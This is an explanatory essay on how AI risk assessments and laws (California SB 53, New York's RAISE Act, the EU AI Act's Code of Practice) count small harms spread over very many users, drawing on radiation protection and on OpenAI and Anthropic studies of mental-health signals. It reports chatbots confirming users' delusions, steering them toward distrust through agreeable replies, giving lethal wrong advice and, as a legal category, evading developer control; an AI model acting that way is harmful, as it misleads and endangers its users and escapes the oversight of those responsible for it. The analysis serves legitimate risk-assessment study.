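# Counting small harms spread across very many people in AI risk assessments

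## What diffuse harm is and how a total is built up

A diffuse harm is very small, or very unlikely, for each person but falls on very many people. Traffic noise and low-level air pollution are familiar examples. AI could be another source because its products have spread so fast. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users, less than four years after launching ChatGPT. Anyone assessing the risks of such a product has to decide whether a harm that no user would notice should count when a billion people bear it. Multiplying by a billion can turn a tiny harm per person into a very large total. It also magnifies any error in the estimate of that harm, and for effects this small the estimate is often only a guess.

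Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that even modest effects of AI may matter when they persist, reinforce one another or extend across large populations. In their view, such effects get less attention than catastrophes because no single event reveals them. They also say that repeated use of an AI system is not in itself evidence of harm, and that an assessor must name the bad outcome and show how it is connected to that use.

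### Three kinds of diffuse harm

The definition covers three quite different things, which people often confuse. The examples below use invented figures to show the arithmetic.

One kind of diffuse harm is a tiny chance of grave harm to each person. Suppose that using a chatbot adds 1 in 10 million to each user's yearly chance of a serious injury, perhaps because it occasionally gives wrong advice about a medicine. Among 1 billion users, that makes 100 extra injuries a year. No user would notice the added risk, and the people injured could not tell that the chatbot had caused their injuries. Statisticians would struggle to tell as well. If one user in a thousand suffers such an injury every year anyway, that is about a million injuries. Chance alone changes that count by a thousand or so from year to year, which would hide an extra 100.

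Other harms are certain but trivial. If the same chatbot wastes one minute of each user's time every week, 1 billion users lose 52 billion minutes a year, or about 99,000 person-years. The multiplication is correct, but each user loses only 52 minutes. Philosophers disagree about whether losses of this size can ever add up to something grave. As the legal scholar Smuha observed in *Beyond the individual* (2021), people are unlikely to challenge a harm that is small compared with the effort and expense of challenging it.

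The remaining kind is a tiny push on something that people share, such as an election or trust in information. Suppose 40 million people vote in a country, and 20 million of them use a chatbot that spreads a false story about one candidate. If one user in a thousand switches from that candidate to the rival, 20,000 votes move and the gap between the candidates changes by 40,000. This flips the result if the first candidate would have won by 30,000 votes, but not if the lead was 500,000. Multiplying a harm per voter by the number of voters therefore does not measure the damage, which depends on whether the pushes together are large enough to change the result. If the result changes, the harm also falls on the 20 million voters who never used the chatbot.

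Smuha's own classification makes a similar distinction between "collective harm", the sum of the harms to the members of a group, and "societal harm", which is damage to an interest of society at large. Her example is a biased facial recognition system, which wrongs the individuals it misjudges. The collective harm is the sum of those wrongs. Everyone else, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and adding up the individual cases does not capture the damage to that interest. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, applies a related idea to markets. Recommendation, ranking and nudging by AI systems are usually lawful and may do no clear harm to any one person, but over time they can change how a whole population behaves.

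### The general formula

Definitions of risk usually have two ingredients. In the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, risk means the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. In *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for ranking AI harms, the combination is a product: the probability that a system makes an error, malfunctions or falls to an attacker, multiplied by the expected impact. To get a total for a population, an assessor can work out a product of this sort for each person and add the results:

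total harm = Σ *r*(*dᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is person *i*'s exposure to the possible cause, for instance in hours of chatbot use. The response model *r* is the assumed curve that turns exposure into a probability or an amount of harm. The severity *sᵢ* is how bad the harm is for that person, and Σ means adding over everyone. For the injuries, *r* gives a tiny probability of a severe harm, while for the lost minute it gives a certainty of a very slight one. The election does not fit the sum as it stands, since no voter has a separate share of the harm. An assessor could instead estimate the probability that the pushes together change the result and multiply it by how bad a wrong result would be, which gives one large term instead of millions of small ones.

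When harms depend on chance, the total is an average, and very different situations can have the same average. If the 100 injuries happen independently of one another, the actual number in most years will be between about 80 and 120. A 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a single failure that injures all billion users at once also averages 100 injuries a year, but almost every year would pass without any injury. Each user faces the same risk in both cases.

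Some risk assessments never add up the harm across people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contains a matrix that plots the frequency of a hazard against its severity. The number of people affected matters only in the definitions of the severity classes, where a consequential error is critical if it affects many individuals and major if it affects a few. A lost minute would probably rank as minor whether a thousand or a billion people lost it, because it causes no long-term harm. There is also legal doubt about whether everything should be put into numbers. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University as partner, starts from the puzzle that the Act's definition of risk implies quantification, but the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which call for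 qualitative judgement.

### Dose, LNT and collective dose

Radiation protection has used sums of this form for decades. Most national radiation rules follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that dates from 1928. Its 2007 recommendations define the relevant terms.

Radiation dose is based on the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Radiation protection usually uses effective dose, which adjusts that energy for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv), but one sievert is a large dose, so most figures are in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. The ICRP's limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year from regulated sources, excluding their own medical care, and its limit for workers is 20 mSv a year on average. In later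 guidance, the ICRP notes that effective dose is mostly used for doses below 100 mSv.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is a response model in which risk is proportional to dose, so even the smallest dose carries some risk. On this assumption, the ICRP puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at about 5% per sievert, so a dose of 1 mSv adds about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The ICRP has already adjusted the 5% for how often the diseases kill, how many years of life they take and how they affect quality of life, so in the formula it represents response multiplied by severity. Scientists still dispute whether risk is proportional to dose at very low doses.

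Collective dose is the sum of all individual doses in a population, measured in person-sieverts. Twenty people who receive 50 mSv each have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, and so do a million people who receive 0.001 mSv each. Under LNT, *r*(*d*) is a constant *k* times the dose. If severity *s* is also the same for everyone, *k* and *s* move outside the sum, so the expected total harm depends only on the collective dose and is the same for both groups. With any other response curve, the total also depends on how the dose is spread, so it can't be calculated from collective dose alone. The ICRP recommends using collective dose mainly to compare protective measures and advises against using it to calculate cancer deaths from trivial individual doses.

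Radiation is the natural comparison for diffuse harm from AI because its regulators also faced small exposures, large populations and effects too small to observe. By the mid-1950s the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) had accepted that nobody could show whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation causes no cancer at all, but it still had to give advice.

The comparison is limited because, in radiation protection, a larger dose makes cancer more probable but not more severe. Radiation cancers therefore belong entirely with the tiny chances of grave harm, like the chatbot injuries. Large doses also damage tissue directly, and that damage does get worse with dose, but only above a threshold far higher than diffuse doses. Radiation thus has no counterpart to the lost minute or the election.

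### The choices inside the sum

Filling in the formula requires several choices, and each can change the answer. In the example of the chatbot with 100 injuries a year, suppose that 50 million heavy users each spend 10 hours a week with it, or 500 million hours in total. The other 950 million users also spend 500 million hours a week in total, a little over half an hour each. A study of the heavy users finds that the chatbot adds one in a million to their yearly chance of serious injury. Nobody has studied the light users.

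Before adding up harms, the assessor decides which ones to count. *AI Harmonics* includes physical, psychological and otherwise consequential damage, so an injury qualifies, but it is doubtful whether a lost minute does. The framework also ties risk to errors, malfunctions and exploitation, so it seems to exclude the lawful ranking and nudging that concern Kommerskollegium, however many people they affect.

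The next choice is who counts as exposed and what unit to measure exposure in. Hours are convenient, but two people with 10 hours each may have had very different exposures. Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can make it more credible, and that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. They therefore regard accumulation as more than a count of small failures.

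The next step is to choose a response model, which relates risk to hours of use. If risk is proportional to hours, the heavy users suffer 50 injuries a year and the light users another 50, which gives the original 100. If there is a threshold at one hour a week, the light users suffer none and the total is 50. If risk grows with the square of the hours, the light users suffer between two and three injuries and the total is about 53. All three curves are consistent with the study, so up to half of the total depends on an assumption about people whom nobody has examined. The direction of the effect can also differ between people. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little or no difference for the rest.

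The assessor must also choose where to stop adding. A cut-off is a rule to ignore exposures or risks below some level. A cut-off at one hour a week gives a total of 50, the same as the threshold did. But a threshold is a claim that the light users are unharmed, whereas an assessor who applies a cut-off may well believe that 50 of them are injured every year. The assessor must also limit the period counted, since ten years of use at the original rate would bring 1,000 injuries. The ICRP's formal definition of collective dose accordingly includes a lowest individual dose, a highest individual dose and a period.

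Weighing means choosing how severe each harm is, so that unlike harms can be compared. Measuring the chatbot would not settle which severities are right. Suppose the assessor counts a serious injury as the loss of 10 years of healthy life. The 100 injuries then amount to 1,000 years, against 99,000 person-years of wasted time, so the wasted time looks 99 times worse. If the assessor instead counts a minute of waiting as only a hundredth as bad as a minute of life lost, the wasted time amounts to 990 years, and the two harms are about equal.

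The choice of weights can determine whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose a safety notice prevents 50 of the injuries and takes each of a billion users one minute a year to read. It saves 500 years of healthy life and uses about 1,900 person-years of attention. If all minutes count equally, the notice does more harm than good. If a minute of reading counts for a hundredth of a minute of life, the reading time counts as only 19 years and the notice is easily worthwhile. Safeguards on such a widely used product also cause diffuse harms, and an assessor who adds up tiny harms has to include them.

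A total is also only one possible basis for a decision. The ICRP asks whether an activity does more good than harm, and whether doses and the number of people exposed are as low as reasonably achievable (the ALARA duty). Its dose limits, by contrast, apply to each individual regardless of how many others are exposed. If a regulator set only such a limit for the chatbot, say an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, even the heavy users would be well within it, and the product would pass whether it had a thousand users or a billion.

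## Which harms AI risk rules let into the count

California, New York and the European Union each define the risks that developers of the most capable AI models must assess. Developers don't have to assess a harm outside the definition, however many people suffer it. The two American laws leave out most diffuse harms, while the European rules include some of them under certain conditions.

### Single incidents in California and New York

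California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion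 or theft if a person did it.

Suppose 1,000 people die in a year because a chatbot gave each of them, in separate conversations, wrong advice about a medicine. The total is twenty times the law's minimum, but the deadliest single incident has one victim, so the risk is not catastrophic. A lawyer could argue that the incident was one faulty update that affected all the conversations, since the law does not define the word. The deaths would probably still fall outside the definition, because mistaken medical advice is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, and it is hard to describe an unintended error as murder or assault. The law also excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, so it would not cover advice that the chatbot had repeated from a public website. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore probably not be enough to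 make these deaths count.

The law does add up small losses within one incident. If an AI agent running without supervision tricked 20 million people out of $60 each in a single campaign, the loss would be $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretence is on the list, so the risk would probably qualify even though nobody lost more than $60. California sets no minimum loss per person for property, but it does set a minimum for harm to people, since each of the 50 must die or suffer a serious injury. The 99,000 person-years of wasted time in the earlier example do not count because they involve no injury or damage to property.

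The same law sets a threshold much lower than 50 for some of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A death after ordinary bad advice is unlikely to meet either condition. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will compile a yearly report on critical safety incidents, which would probably also leave out the 1,000 deaths.

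Part of the explanation is political. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on the bill, describes a "very light-touch approach" that is much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed the year before. Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further to meet opponents' concerns, exempting publicly available information and falls in the value of shares, and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The exemption for shares removes one of the most common ways a very large loss can be spread thinly over many people.

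There is also a reasonable case for leaving separate deaths to other laws. A victim's family can sue, as Megan Garcia did in 2024 when she alleged that a Character.ai chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company denied the allegations. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate the psychological harm that AI systems may cause. But a family can sue only if someone can connect the death with the chatbot, which is rarely possible when the added risk to each user is tiny.

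New York's original definition left more room for such totals. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that the harm did not have to come from a single incident. A developer's use, storage or release of a model only had to cause or materially enable it, so 1,000 deaths from one released model would have passed the numerical test.

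The original Act also covered a wider range of conduct. Besides weapons, it included anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Someone who gave strangers lethal medical advice might well be reckless, so one could argue that the 1,000 deaths counted. A developer could have answered that the patients themselves took the wrong dose. When an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, the Act required proof that the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that the person's conduct was foreseeable and that the developer could have prevented the harm.

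Legislators then replaced this definition with California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of the same listed kinds. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The change lowered the minimum number of victims from 100 to 51, but it also excluded people harmed in separate incidents, however many there are. This exclusion affects what developers must assess and publish, but it doesn't permit them to cause the harm, because the Act leaves their duties under other laws unchanged.

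### Reach and capability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require harm to come from a single incident. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models. The references to reach and scale both suggest diffuse harm, and many small risks to individuals fit naturally under public health.

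Providers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials.

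Harmful manipulation comes closest to a diffuse harm. The Code describes it as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A campaign that used a chatbot to spread a false story about an election candidate would fit, even if it swayed only one user in a thousand. A chatbot that got the story wrong by accident might affect the vote just as much, but the distortion would be hard to call strategic. For the same reason, it is doubtful that emotional dependence on a pleasant, attentive product would fit if nobody had targeted the user.

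Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they use include public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. A signatory therefore has to consider mental health when it makes the list, but it may conclude that the risk is not systemic.

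An appendix to the Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from the Act's definition: the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement: a risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors or events to do disproportionate damage. A diffuse harm usually grows with reach, but it is often slow and tends to come from millions of ordinary uses instead of a few dramatic events. The appendix doesn't give weights for these characteristics or specify how many of them a risk must have. Elsewhere the Code lists the number of users as a possible source of risk and the speed of a model's adoption as something signatories should take into account.

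The hardest condition for diffuse harms to meet is the link to advanced capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting call it the core of the definition and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. But an older, cheaper model may be just as good at wasting a minute of someone's time or keeping a lonely person talking. If a billion people use that model, the harm is large because of its popularity and has little to do with how advanced the model is.

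The 1,000 deaths from wrong medical advice are harder to classify. They affect public health, they increase with the number of users, and happening in separate conversations does not exclude them. But weaker models probably make such mistakes more often, and a risk that shrinks as models improve fits poorly with the phrase "specific to high-impact capabilities". On the other hand, people may follow advice more readily when it comes from a model that is nearly always right. Deciding whether these deaths count therefore requires evidence about how users behave, as well as the definition.

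A signatory can again leave out how many people a risk affects when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do. A model has the same capabilities whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a tier based on capabilities alone would not reflect the number of users. Signatories may add estimates of risk to their tiers, and for other systemic risks they may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable. They may consider the number of users at this step, but they can meet the tier requirement without doing so.

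### What a developer's framework has to cover

These definitions set the minimum that large developers' published safety frameworks must cover. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting name models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of those subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules. Companies of that size also have to take the American laws into account.

In California and New York, a developer's framework has to cover only catastrophic risk. It would have to include persuasion if, for example, a model acting on its own could persuade people to hand over $1 billion in one campaign. Otherwise the developer can leave out persuasion, manipulation and emotional dependence. A signatory of the European Code must assess harmful manipulation and define at least one tier of risk that its model has not yet reached. The Code does not set the number of people or the amount of damage at which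 manipulation becomes unacceptable, so the company proposes and justifies its own standard. The company has to include emotional dependence only if it identifies it as a systemic risk. A developer could meet all of these requirements without estimating how many of its users become dependent on a chatbot or how much worse off they are.

### Where breadth goes in a severity grid

Once a harm is in the assessment, many organisations place it on a grid of likelihood against severity, like the hazard matrix described earlier. The Code gives "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as an example. On such a grid, the number of people affected can count only by changing the likelihood or severity rating.

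When each person faces a tiny chance of grave harm, the rating depends on whether the assessor enters the likelihood for one user or for all users together. For a single user of the chatbot with the 1-in-10-million risk, severe injury is extraordinarily unlikely and would be a low priority on many grids. Across all 1 billion users, about 100 severe injuries a year are practically certain, which moves the same harm to the other end of the likelihood scale. A certain but trivial harm, such as a wasted minute, already has the highest possible likelihood, so the number of people affected can change its rating only if the severity levels take account of that number.

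MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, is a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech has published the definitions of these levels that the experts used, which cover ten types of harm. The table applies these definitions to some invented cases.

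| Invented case | Type of harm in the survey | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One person dies | Physical harm | Substantial |
| 1,000 people die after 1,000 separate conversations | Physical harm | Severe |
| One million people are severely injured and nobody dies | Physical harm | Minor |
| 1 billion users lose $1 each | Financial loss | Severe |
| A leak exposes identifiable data about 2 million people | Privacy | Severe |
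| A false story changes the result of one election | Democratic norms | Probably minor |
| 1 billion users lose 52 minutes each | No matching type | None |
| 10 million users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot | No matching type | None |

The 1,000 deaths that California excludes are rated severe here because the experts judged all the harm a risk might cause over five years, without having to trace it to a single incident. Deaths, financial losses and privacy breaches move up the scale as their totals grow, but any number of severe injuries without a death is rated minor, so one death outranks a million severe injuries. A smaller problem is that severe financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

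The rating of lost time depends on whether it counts as a "direct financial loss". If an assessor valued the lost 52 minutes per user at $10 an hour, the total would be about $8.7 billion, which is a severe loss. If lost time is not a direct financial loss, the same harm has no severity level. When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts used only the highest level among them, so a modest effect on health, privacy and money at once ranks no higher than the worst of the three alone.

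The lack of a type for psychological harm is more serious. One of the 24 risks is overreliance on AI, which the survey defines to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties. An expert who expected AI to make hundreds of millions of people slightly lonelier could not have recorded this on the scale. Yet on average the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce it. For overreliance, they were presumably thinking of other consequences, such as deaths or economic damage, because psychological harm could not count as catastrophic under the survey's definitions.

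### The dispute over cumulative harms

Kommerskollegium, in its April 2026 analysis, and Li and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, both argue that safety rules and assessments overlook harms that build up gradually. Li and colleagues concentrate on what repeated use does to a person or an institution, while Kommerskollegium is more concerned with lawful influence on millions of people at once. A rule that covers only single incidents tends to exclude both.

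Li and colleagues call the problem "trajectory neglect". They give two reasons for it besides the lack of a single revealing event. A gradual change is hard to attribute, because a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. It is also hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would pass it, but over many sessions the assistant may make it harder for that person to consider other explanations.

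Li and colleagues' central point is that a developer who has checked a sample of outputs and found nothing unacceptable has not shown that months of use are safe. This seems right, and it applies equally to a count of incidents. They offer their scenario only as something to test, and they do not rank cumulative harms as equal to existential ones. They acknowledge that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so they would require more evidence for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task. Long studies can also intrude on privacy, since a company may have to examine sensitive conversations to detect a harmful pattern.

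Kommerskollegium reviews the EU's laws and finds a different obstacle in each. Product safety law covers effects on mental health, but in practice only when they are concrete, immediate and attributable to the product. The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they materially distort behaviour and cause harm. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess systemic risks, but sets no enforceable level at which a gradual effect from lawful content would oblige a regulator to act. Its strictest duties do begin at 45 million monthly users, which shows that lawmakers can base duties on how many people a service reaches.

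The Code of Practice makes harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, so Kommerskollegium goes too far in claiming that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not address behavioural influence on users. The criticism holds better for influence that nobody intends as manipulation, such as a ranking system that maximises the time people spend on an app. Kommerskollegium's evidence is stronger on the existence of such effects than on their size. It cites large experiments in which platforms measurably changed people's emotions and political participation, but accepts that researchers still disagree about how much filter bubbles matter. It wants regulators to recognise cumulative harms as a category within existing laws and proposes no new ones.

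Fearnley and colleagues accept part of this argument. They work in system safety, where engineers identify what could go wrong with a whole system and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For decades, the field took harm to mean physical harm to people, property or the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including even passing frustration or sadness. A system that causes some distress can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. They therefore include small harms at the start and judge their importance later, whereas SB 53 excludes harms below a high minimum before the assessment begins.

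Fearnley and colleagues would keep systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, out of safety assessments. Such harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system, so engineers cannot find them by testing a model's outputs. They also worry that "safety" would come to mean avoiding everything bad, and they quote a journalist who asks readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Of the three kinds of diffuse harm, their proposal can include slight distress to very many people and tiny chances of grave harm, but it leaves out small effects on something that people share.

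The difficulty of testing does not separate psychological from systemic harms as neatly as the proposal requires. Fearnley and colleagues use a "bow-tie" diagram to show how engineers could handle psychological harm. An unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and safeguards in between. This works when there is an event, but Li and colleagues' distrustful user never receives an abusive reply, so an assessor would struggle to fill in the middle.

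One of Fearnley and colleagues' own examples raises the same problem. Dora is an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If it takes all the easy cases, doctors may be left with only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. Burnout is a psychological harm, but here it would come from a changed pattern of work rather than from any single call.

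Their practical objection is still a good reason not to ask engineers for a number they have no method of producing, but it is a weaker reason for leaving systemic harms uncounted altogether. Fearnley and colleagues assign those harms to the wider field of "ethical AI", which assumes that someone in that field will assess them. According to Kommerskollegium, market surveillance authorities in the EU deal with products and platform regulators deal with services, but no single regulator is responsible for risks to society.

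## How many people are exposed, and to what

To count the harm a chatbot does to people's mental health, an assessor has to know how many people use it, how much and for what. The companies hold most of this information and have published some of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

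OpenAI published shares of users rather than numbers of people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first share to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that month, and got about 560,000 people. Applying the share for signs of suicidal planning gives 1.2 million. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for help with their mental health, but OpenAI had not measured that. Its share would also include someone who seemed manic while asking for help with a business plan. With a billion weekly users, the same shares would give 700,000 and 1.5 million people, although OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

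These numbers are easy to misuse even if they are accurate. The groups overlap, so adding them up to about 3 million counts some people two or three times. The number of different people could be as low as 1.2 million. Yearly totals also can't be worked out from weekly figures alone. If the same 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly number is 560,000, but if different people do so each week, it is 29 million. The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted, since the signs appear among 0.07% of users but in only 0.01% of messages.

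### False alarms when a sign is rare

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like, and its system flags conversations that seem to match them. Any such system misses some real cases and flags some people who are well. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, the test finds all 100 who are sick and wrongly flags about 10,000 who are healthy. About 99% of the positive results are wrong, even though the test gives the correct result for 99% of people.

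The same arithmetic applies to the 560,000. If *f* is the share of users the system flags, *s* the share of real cases it detects and *a* the share of unaffected users it flags by mistake, then

true share = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

The table uses invented error rates. It assumes that 0.07% is the share of users flagged, before any correction for errors, and that the system detects 80% of real cases.

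| Unaffected users flagged by mistake | False alarms among the 560,000 | People who really show signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700,000 |
| 0.03% | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.05% | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.07% | 560,000 | 0 |

In the last row, every flag is a false alarm, even though the system is right about 99.93% of unaffected users. OpenAI did not say in its post how often its flags are wrong or whether it corrected its estimates for this, so an outsider can't tell which row is closest to the truth. It did say that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results.

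OpenAI could fairly easily estimate what share of the flags are correct by having clinicians review a random thousand of the flagged users' conversations. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the first row, the system misses 140,000 people among more than 799 million it did not flag, or about 1 in 5,700, so clinicians would have to read a huge number of ordinary conversations to find a few. They still would not find people who are unwell but never show it to ChatGPT.

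### Prevalence and harm caused

Suppose that the 1.2 million figure for suicidal planning is exactly right. It still does not show that ChatGPT harmed 1.2 million people, or anyone. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in distress. The number of cases the product causes is the result of a subtraction:

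cases caused = users × (rate among users − rate the same people would have had without the product)

If 0.15% of a chatbot's 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that is 1.2 million people. The chatbot accounts for 80,000 of those cases if the rate without it would have been 0.14%, but prevents 80,000 if the rate would have been 0.16%. The published figure is 0.15% either way, so readers cannot tell from it alone whether the chatbot does more harm than good.

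The second rate is seldom available because nobody can observe the same people over the same week without the chatbot. People who don't use chatbots are a poor substitute, since they may differ in age, income or health, and some users turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. National health surveys usually ask about symptoms over months or a year, while OpenAI looks for signs in one week's text, so subtracting one rate from the other would mostly measure the difference between the methods. Randomised trials, which assign people to use a chatbot or not, can estimate the second rate, but only for the people and weeks they cover.

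Even an exact count of the extra cases caused by AI would miss some harm. A chatbot that encourages a user's existing delusion may turn a mild episode into a severe one without adding a new case. For this kind of harm, prevalence is useful for estimating how many people a bad response would affect most. An assessor would also need to know how often these people receive bad responses and how much worse those responses make their condition.

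OpenAI's safety tests do not show how often its models respond badly in average use. The new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. But OpenAI chose these test cases because earlier models had handled them badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates are not representative. Applying the other 9% to 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000 bad responses a week, therefore does not produce a meaningful estimate.

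### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, so the company was studying its own product. The study looked for "disempowerment", which it defines as a person coming to hold false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

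A single conversation rarely shows what a user's values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each type of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for instance, counts as severe potential for distorting beliefs. Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: emotional attachment, dependence, treating the chatbot as an authority, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

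Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two types were rarer but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018% the user had acted on the chatbot's guidance in a way that seemed contrary to their own values. Typically they had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it.

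Sharma and colleagues regard the last two rates as a probable lower bound, since many people never notice that they have been misled, or never return to tell the chatbot. Such missed cases do lower the measured rates, but false alarms raise them. When they compared the classifier's ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level. On a four-level scale this is a loose test, because a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

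The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different kinds of users may have begun to leave feedback.

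For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, according to the study. These could involve 76,000 people with one such conversation each, or 7,600 people with ten each. The second might well be worse if distorted beliefs take hold through repetition, but the study can't distinguish the two because privacy rules limited it to single conversations. A low rate per conversation can also add up to a high rate per person. If these conversations were spread randomly across users, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one. The spread is almost certainly not random, so most heavy users probably have none and a few have many.

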